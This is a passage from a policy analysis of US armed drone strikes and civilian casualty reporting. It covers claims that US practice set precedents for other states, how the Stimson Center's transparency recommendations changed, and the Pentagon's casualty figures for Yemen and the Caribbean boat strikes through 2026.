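The Stimson Center's clearest example of precedent was Britain's killing of Reyaad Khan, a British citizen, in a Royal Air Force drone strike in Syria in August 2015. In a footnote to the Action Plan, it wrote that Britain had "followed the U.S. precedent" of killing its own citizen in a third country and calling it self-defence, as the United States had done with Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen.

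The two cases are alike, and the American one came first, but Stimson offered no evidence that British officials relied on it. Britain could have claimed its right to self-defence under the UN Charter without any American example. It was also fighting Islamic State alongside the United States and flying US-made drones, which may explain the similarity.

Britain did not copy American silence either. The prime minister, David Cameron, announced the strike to Parliament the following month. The government did refuse to release its legal advice, a refusal that Rights Watch UK challenged in 2017. Stimson suggested the refusal might reflect American influence, but British governments had kept such advice confidential long before they had armed drones.

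The evidence of influence is better for France, at least on the decision to arm drones. When France announced in September 2017 that it would arm its US-made Reapers, the defence minister, Florence Parly, noted that several close partners had already decided to arm theirs. French forces then used the drones differently. According to Lushenko, they struck selectively in Mali, in consultation with a UN-authorised peacekeeping mission.

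The clearest evidence of US influence is the joint declaration on the export and use of armed drones, which the Obama administration launched in October 2016 and 53 countries signed. The 2015 US export policy influenced the early discussions. The signatories agreed to begin developing global standards, and the United States, Britain, Germany, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands took on the drafting. China, a major exporter, did not take part.

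By June 2018 the drafters had not finished the standards. Some governments feared they would be a "veneer of oversight" with no real controls, and critics asked whether the US programme met them. PAX's *Outcome report Geneva Informal Roundtable Meeting on Military Drones in Africa* (2023) records a participant's remark that efforts to regulate armed drones seemed to have stalled in multilateral institutions. The declaration is good evidence that Washington could bring governments into talks, but not that it changed how any of them used drones.

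Most states that use armed drones now do so in ways that owe little to the US model. Lushenko wrote that they mainly strike inside their own borders, with little or no outside oversight. Ethiopia's war in Tigray fits this description, and so does Sudan's civil war, where both the army and the rival Rapid Support Forces have used armed drones. Governments were bombing rebels on their own territory long before armed drones existed, so the drone strikes in these wars can be explained without an American precedent.

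In December 2021, the United States reportedly raised humanitarian concerns about Turkish drones in Ethiopia. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Strengthening Turkish Policy on Drone Exports* (2022), Turkey reportedly replied that it was in touch with all parties and attached humanitarian provisions to its arms sales. Turkey did not use US conduct as a justification in either answer.

Other states have also ignored American restraint. The United States long refused to sell its larger armed drones to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, in keeping with the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement among exporters. An expert in The Cipher Brief's *The Drone Series: A New Battle in the Air* thought the agreement slowed the spread of these drones at first. But it did not include China or Israel, and Turkey did not appear to feel bound by it. If exporters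 put their own interests ahead of the American example on sales, they will probably do the same on casualty figures.

A more modest version of Stohl's claim is easier to defend. A government that has already decided to strike can cite American practice as an excuse, and US officials who withhold their own figures are in a weak position to demand figures from anyone else. The Heritage Foundation's *Drone Strikes*, though dismissive of the programme's critics, accepts that the United States has a practical interest in encouraging others to observe the law of war.

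### The case against publishing every strike

Publishing the legal justification for each strike carries the greatest risk to intelligence sources. To explain why a man was a lawful target, the government has to reveal some of what it knew about him, and his associates may work out who passed it on. The date and place of a strike reveal much less, because people nearby already know about the explosion. Stimson's general rule does not distinguish between these kinds of information, although Stimson did want the independent reviews to protect sources and methods.

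The public seems to care about the reason for secrecy. Myrick (2023), in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, found that people accepted secret talks more readily when the talks involved sensitive information than when a government wanted to avoid criticism at home. If the same is true of strikes, officials could more easily defend withholding evidence about an informant than withholding a yearly total.

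A host country's leader who has privately agreed to US strikes may withdraw consent if Washington starts announcing them. The United States would then have to stop, or strike without consent and on weaker legal ground. It had already faced this choice in Pakistan. By Lushenko's account, President Pervez Musharraf may have welcomed strikes in 2004 and later withdrew consent, and Obama expanded them anyway. But secret consent leaves people living under the strikes unable to hold their own government responsible for allowing them. The Action Plan made no specific exception for host governments that demand secrecy.

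Some people doubt that openness would win anyone over. The Heritage Foundation thought the critics cared little about whether the strikes complied with the law, and mainly objected that the United States could not truly be in an armed conflict with a loose organisation like al-Qaeda. Publishing the legal basis of each strike would not answer that objection.

Opponents of the strikes had their own objections. A reviewer in the Libertarian Institute's *US Drone Policy Goes from Bad to Worse* praised part of the Action Plan but called the whole programme assassination. Win Without War's *A more humane extrajudicial killing program?* (2021) made a similar complaint about the Biden administration's review of the rules, warning that "a slightly more restrained global endless war is still a global endless war".

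Such critics think orderly disclosure can make unlawful killing look respectable. Obama gave them reason to think so, since he published the 2016 figures partly to strengthen support for drone strikes, which he expected to continue. But opponents also need official records to show whom the strikes killed and to contest the government's reasons.

### From openness to scope

By 2021 Stohl had moved somewhat closer to these critics' views. An intermediate step was a November 2020 report by Daniel Mahanty and Yousif, which the Center for Civilians in Conflict produced with Stimson. Mahanty had been one of the eleven advisers on the Action Plan. The report examined the drawbacks of keeping broad powers to use lethal force as the "endless war" entered its twentieth year.

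Stohl and Dick then wrote *A New Agenda for US Drone Policy and the Use of Lethal Force*, which the Stimson Center launched on 29 April 2021. They argued that three administrations had turned an exceptional tactic into a normal one, with "no discernible endgame". They said secrecy had helped the strikes spread to new countries and to groups with little or no connection to the 11 September 2001 attacks. They traced the problem to a policy of preventing terrorism by force and saw the drone as only the best-known symbol of that policy.

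Stohl's recommendations changed between 2018 and 2021. Stimson's 2018 Action Plan urged President Trump to follow the procedures for choosing targets in Obama's Presidential Policy Guidance. In Defense One's *Redraw the Limits on Lethal Force Against Terror Groups* (2021), Stohl and Dick advised President Biden not to revive Obama's approach at all. The Action Plan had also left aside legal arguments about the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force, which presidents have used to justify strikes on al-Qaeda and groups they link to it. In Responsible Statecraft's *It's time to rethink US drone policy* (2021), Stohl and Dick called for the repeal of both that law and the 2002 authorization for the Iraq war.

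Their main recommendations, in that article and in The Hill's *Congress's role in ending the 'forever wars'* (2021), were these:

- The White House should review the whole programme, including its effects on affected communities and the alternatives to force, and publish the findings.
- The administration should set up a permanent system for investigating and responding to civilian harm, and make use of credible outside information.
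- Congress should limit any new authorization to specific theatres of actual armed conflict, give it an expiry date and require a vote before the president adds enemy groups.
- Congress should hold regular hearings and make the government define its opponents, its objectives and its measures of success.
- Congress should require the release of legal opinions and executive guidelines on using force abroad.
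- The Defense and State Departments should create an effective way for injured civilians and bereaved families to seek condolence payments.

The report also covered standards for the transfer and use of armed drones, and the effects of new technology.

In 2018 Stimson had wanted disclosure to show whether the strikes were meeting their goals. Stohl and Dick still wanted this, but they also wanted the government to compare the strikes with other ways of dealing with terrorism, so that the public could decide whether the strikes should continue. The argument about precedent changed less. In Defense One they added that the United States, as a leading drone exporter, risked exporting "a problematic framework for their use" along with the aircraft, but they named no state that had adopted this framework.

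Their new position is open to two objections. First, they wrote that secrecy made it nearly impossible to assess the strategic value of the strikes, yet they were already confident that counterterrorism took up too much of US security policy. Second, Lushenko points to recent studies suggesting that drone strikes can reduce terrorism, both globally and in particular countries. A published review would help settle the matter, so there is good reason to hold one before deciding how far to cut the programme back.

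Repealing the authorizations might also achieve less than hoped. As the Stimson Center report notes, presidents have also relied on covert action and on their constitutional power to use force in self-defence, neither of which depends on the 2001 law.

In September the Stimson Center's *The Long Shadow of 9/11 on Decisions to Use Lethal Force* (2021) repeated the call for a public review and for the repeal of both authorizations. The Biden administration made a more limited change in October 2022, when it restored Obama's requirement of near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians. This was a partial return to the approach that Stohl and Dick had advised Biden to leave behind.

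## Official casualty reporting from 2019 to December 2026

In December 2019, Congress passed the kind of law Schiff had promised, as part of the annual defence authorisation act. That August, while the two chambers were settling the text, a letter on the website of the R Street Institute (2019), a free-market think tank, had asked them to require a count of all US strikes outside areas of active hostilities and of the resulting casualties. Like Stohl, the signatories argued that transparency "can enhance the legitimacy of government actions".

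### What replaced Section 3

Section 1723 of the act restored most of what Trump had revoked, as Just Security's *Hidden Gems* explained. The first report was due on 1 May 2020, and the reporting requirement lasted only until 2022, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Reference Guide*.

Accounts differ on who had to write the Section 1723 report. Just Security described the section as writing the DNI's earlier reporting duty into law, while the Center for Civilians in Conflict said the Pentagon was responsible for at least part of the work. A DNI report could have covered CIA strikes, which a Pentagon report probably would have left out. The government does not appear to have published any report under Section 1723, and it is unclear whether Congress received one.

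The main duties still in force cover less:

- The Section 1057 report lists military operations that harmed civilians. In 2022 Congress added the legal authority for each strike, separate figures for men, women and children, and a statement of whether investigators interviewed witnesses or visited the site.
- A 2023 statute requires the president to notify Congress within 48 hours when US armed forces take part in an attack. Under the U.S. Code, the notice must give the date, the place and the numbers of combatant and civilian casualties.
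- The White House must report to Congress each year on changes to the legal and policy rules for using force.

None of these requires a count of people killed by the CIA, and since January 2017 the public has had no official figure that includes CIA strikes.

The loss of a strike total also leaves gaps in what the public knows about military strikes. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) records that US forces struck two Islamic State sites in Nigeria on 25 December 2025, with the Nigerian government's consent. The Pentagon's casualty report for that year does not mention Nigeria, so a reader cannot tell whether investigators found no harm or never looked into the strikes. Section 3 would have required the government to count these strikes unless the president had classed Nigeria as an area of active hostilities.

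### New rules, a new instruction and the cuts

The White House told Congress in its *Notification of a Change to the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2022) that Biden's October 2022 rules set "rigorous standards and procedures", but the government released the text only after lawsuits. Under the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum*, the president alone decided which places were areas of active hostilities and had to tell the agencies in writing. Agencies could still use force in self-defence under their existing powers.

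Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored the rules from his own first term, as the White House confirmed in its 2026 report. The report does not include the plans for particular countries, in which the Biden review had found weaker protection for civilian men.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon had been changing how it investigated civilian deaths. After deadly strikes in Syria and Afghanistan drew national attention, it adopted an action plan in 2022 and made it a standing instruction in December 2023. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) explain in *From Promise to Peril* that the instruction required commands to assess reports of harm using a common procedure and publish information quarterly. It also gave commanders several ways to respond to victims, including condolence payments, medical care and repairs. A unit that took part in an attack could not assess it, which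 gave some protection against bias but fell short of the independent reviews Stimson had proposed in 2018.

The Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 that the department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives, according to Thompson and colleagues. The department had made progress on staff, institutions and policies by February 2025, but by the end of that fiscal year the staff had fallen from 40 people to nine. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the department also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that current and former officials said the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year.

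Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that senior officers had advised Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, to keep the programme. In August, Rose and Allam reported that a partial restoration was possible. The 2023 instruction remained in force, and the Pentagon's next casualty report described its procedures at length without mentioning the cuts.

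### Three strikes in Yemen

Congress received the Section 1057 report for 2025 in the second week of August 2026, more than three months after the deadline. In *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*, Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, accused the Defense Department of delaying the report for months. The Pentagon estimated that preparing it cost about $2,450, the same as its estimate for the previous year.

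The Department of Defense attributed 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries to three air strikes in the spring 2025 campaign against the Houthis. This armed movement governs much of northern Yemen and had been attacking ships in the Red Sea.

| Date | Place | Civilians killed | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April 2025 | Sanaa | 5 | 25 |
| 17 April 2025 | Ras Isa port | 80 | 171 |
| 28 April 2025 | Near Saada | 68 | 47 |
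| Total | | 153 | 243 |

The Pentagon's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured in the strike near Saada, but the text below it reverses the two figures. Only the table's figures match the totals, since the reversed ones would add up to 132 dead and 264 injured. The Department of Defense posted a version on its website that still contains the error and refers to the Iranian nuclear site at Fordow as "Frodo".

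The Department of Defense reported two civilians killed and two injured in 2024. It said that an air strike at Al Qaim, Iraq, killed a man, and that an accident at a weapons range in Syria killed one child and injured two others.

The entries for Yemen do not separate men, women and children, which the 2022 amendment requires, or estimate how many combatants died. For each strike, the Department of Defense cited the same general authority to attack "a declared hostile force". It did not mention that the building hit near Saada was a detention centre for migrants. According to *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026), an Amnesty International report found that the attack killed and injured dozens of Ethiopian civilians and no combatants.

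The Pentagon also did not say what kind of aircraft carried out the strikes, and the wider campaign used ships as well as planes. The figures are therefore evidence about how the military reports civilian deaths, but they cannot show whether drones kill fewer civilians than other weapons.

### How the Pentagon reached its figures

A strike enters the total only if the military concludes that it "more likely than not" harmed civilians. Staff first try to match a report of harm to a US operation by date, time and place. If they find no match, the command may drop the case. According to the Department of Defense, US Africa Command closed five reports in 2024, four because it could not connect them to an attack.

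If there is a match, the assessors weigh the evidence. They accept a case when there is reason to believe that US forces harmed civilians and the evidence against this is not stronger. This standard is fairly easy to meet, but it establishes only whether a strike harmed at least one civilian. The Department of Defense did not explain how it then arrived at 80 dead at Ras Isa, and it gave single figures, whereas the DNI's summaries had given ranges.

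The count of 153 excludes cases still under review, so it could rise. On 1 February 2026 the military was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen and three reports from Somalia. A year earlier it was assessing eight reports of harm in Yemen during 2024, and the report on 2025 gives no outcome for them.

The units involved assessed the three Yemen strikes using intelligence, imagery and published reports, without visiting the sites or interviewing witnesses. The Department of Defense blamed the "contested nature of the area of operations". This is a good reason for American investigators to stay out of Houthi territory, but a weaker one for not interviewing witnesses, whom they can sometimes reach by telephone or through local organisations.

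An older case suggests that interviews can reveal deaths an earlier review missed. The military had acknowledged that a strike near El Burr in Somalia on 1 April 2018 killed a woman and a child. After civil society groups sent new information, Africa Command reviewed the video again, conducted more interviews and concluded that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. The correction took more than seven years, but the case supports Stohl's argument for reporting strikes individually, since the groups knew which finding to challenge.

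### No payments to the victims

The Department of Defense decided that ex gratia payments were not appropriate for any of the three Yemen strikes. It gave no reason, though officials may have feared that the Houthis would take the money. The law does not require such payments. But Congress has authorised $3 million a year for them with no geographic limit, and in 2021 it removed the condition that recipients be friendly to the United States, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict.

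Thompson and colleagues write that before 2025 the Pentagon often reported few or no condolence payments, even when it had acknowledged harm. But after the Al Qaim strike in 2024, the military contacted the dead man's family to express condolences and was considering a payment. The report on 2025 describes no such contact with families in Yemen. Stohl and Dick had asked in 2021 for an effective way for families to seek condolence payments, and there is little sign of one in the 2025 cases.

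### The independent counts

Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026), a paper for the Costs of War project at Brown University, gives a higher toll for the same campaign, with 208 civilians killed and 341 injured between 15 March and 6 May 2025. The Yemeni group's staff visited several of the sites and held 59 interviews with survivors, relatives, witnesses and others for the study, which also covered earlier US strikes. The Yemen Data Project, another monitoring group, counted at least 238 killed and 467 injured, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Pentagon says it killed at least 150 Yemeni civilians last year*.

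The Pentagon's death toll is about three quarters of Mwatana's and just under two thirds of the Yemen Data Project's. For 2009 to 2015, the official range was about one sixth of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's. The gap may have narrowed because the Yemen campaign was short and its worst strikes hit a port and a detention centre, where officials would have struggled to class the dead as fighters, so the narrower gap does not prove that the government has become more candid.

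The format of the figures is a clearer improvement, because including dates and places allows a closer comparison than the DNI's totals did. The Pentagon's and Mwatana's totals differ by 55 deaths, some of which may have occurred in the 15 incidents still under review.

The Department of Defense said that its figures differ from those of other organisations because it has intelligence and operational records that they lack, and because press reports can be incomplete or wrong. That is a fair point about many strikes, but it is less persuasive for these, where Mwatana had witnesses and the Pentagon had none. An unnamed official told Turse that the Pentagon's totals were "lowball numbers".

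### Yemen and Somalia as war zones

The Department of Defense treated Yemen and Somalia, along with Iraq, as "declared theaters of active armed conflict", so every civilian death it listed occurred in one. It later added Syria in the version on its website. It explained that the term no longer appears in the law it came from and has no definition in military doctrine, and that it had chosen these countries to be consistent with earlier reports. The choice matches the report on 2018 but not the report on 2024, in which it named only Iraq and Syria.

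The label is reasonable for Yemen in spring 2025 because US forces and the Houthis were openly fighting. The White House justified the strikes as self-defence against attacks on American forces. But a list that changes from year to year does little to distinguish battlefield strikes from strikes elsewhere. The Pentagon says it obeys the law of war in every conflict, whatever the label.

### The boat strikes

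Since September 2025 the US military has attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the administration says were carrying drugs. The strikes had killed more than 200 people by August 2026, according to a tally of the death tolls published after each strike, cited by Singh and Ali (2026) in *US military operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, official says*. Turse counted more than 120 of those deaths in 2025. The Pentagon's casualty report lists none of them. US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, found no incident in 2025 in which civilian casualties were more likely than not.

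The disagreement is over who counts as a civilian. The White House says the targets belong to drug-trafficking groups it has designated as terrorist organisations, and that the strikes are self-defence. The Department of Defense does not count civilians who have lost their legal protection by engaging in hostilities. It referred readers of the Southern Command section to its definitions of "civilian" and "combatant", but did not say which definition the dead met or what evidence it had about any of them.

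Annie Shiel of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Responsible Statecraft that the dead were civilians, "people simply accused of a crime, outside of armed conflict". Human Rights Watch calls the strikes extrajudicial executions. According to Turse, a senior officer on the Joint Staff said in a classified briefing that some people killed in the first attack, on 2 September 2025, may have been victims of human trafficking.

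Reporting under Section 3 would probably have covered these strikes, because the government describes the targets as terrorists and has not publicly called the waters an area of active hostilities. The DNI would have had to publish a figure for noncombatant deaths, which might also have been zero. The public already knows roughly how many people died, but not the criteria for classing them as combatants, which Stohl had asked the government in June 2016 to publish.

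### What survives of the 2016 order

The Department of Defense still cites the parts of the 2016 order that Trump left in force. It quoted the order's statement that protecting civilians is consistent with the effective use of force, and said that all operations in 2025 followed the practices in Section 2. Those practices include acknowledging responsibility and offering condolences, but the order's qualifications allow commanders to do neither. The department also wrote that minimising civilian casualties can "enhance the legitimacy and sustainability of U.S. operations", whereas Stohl's claim is about disclosing how many civilians the strikes kill.

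Human Rights Watch called such language a facade of respect for international law and wanted the Ras Isa and Saada strikes investigated as possible war crimes. In October, *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Hunke, Karlshoej-Pedersen and Zahn, 2026) said that the military had admitted its biggest civilian harm incidents in years but had not accounted for dozens of victims.

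The report on 2026, due on 1 May 2027, will have to cover the war with Iran, which began in February. US forces hit 13,000 targets there in 40 days, ten times as many as in the Yemen campaign, according to Emily Tripp of Airwars, quoted in Responsible Statecraft. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and reportedly killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Thompson and colleagues wrote in August that the Pentagon had still not released the results of its investigation, more than five months after the strike.
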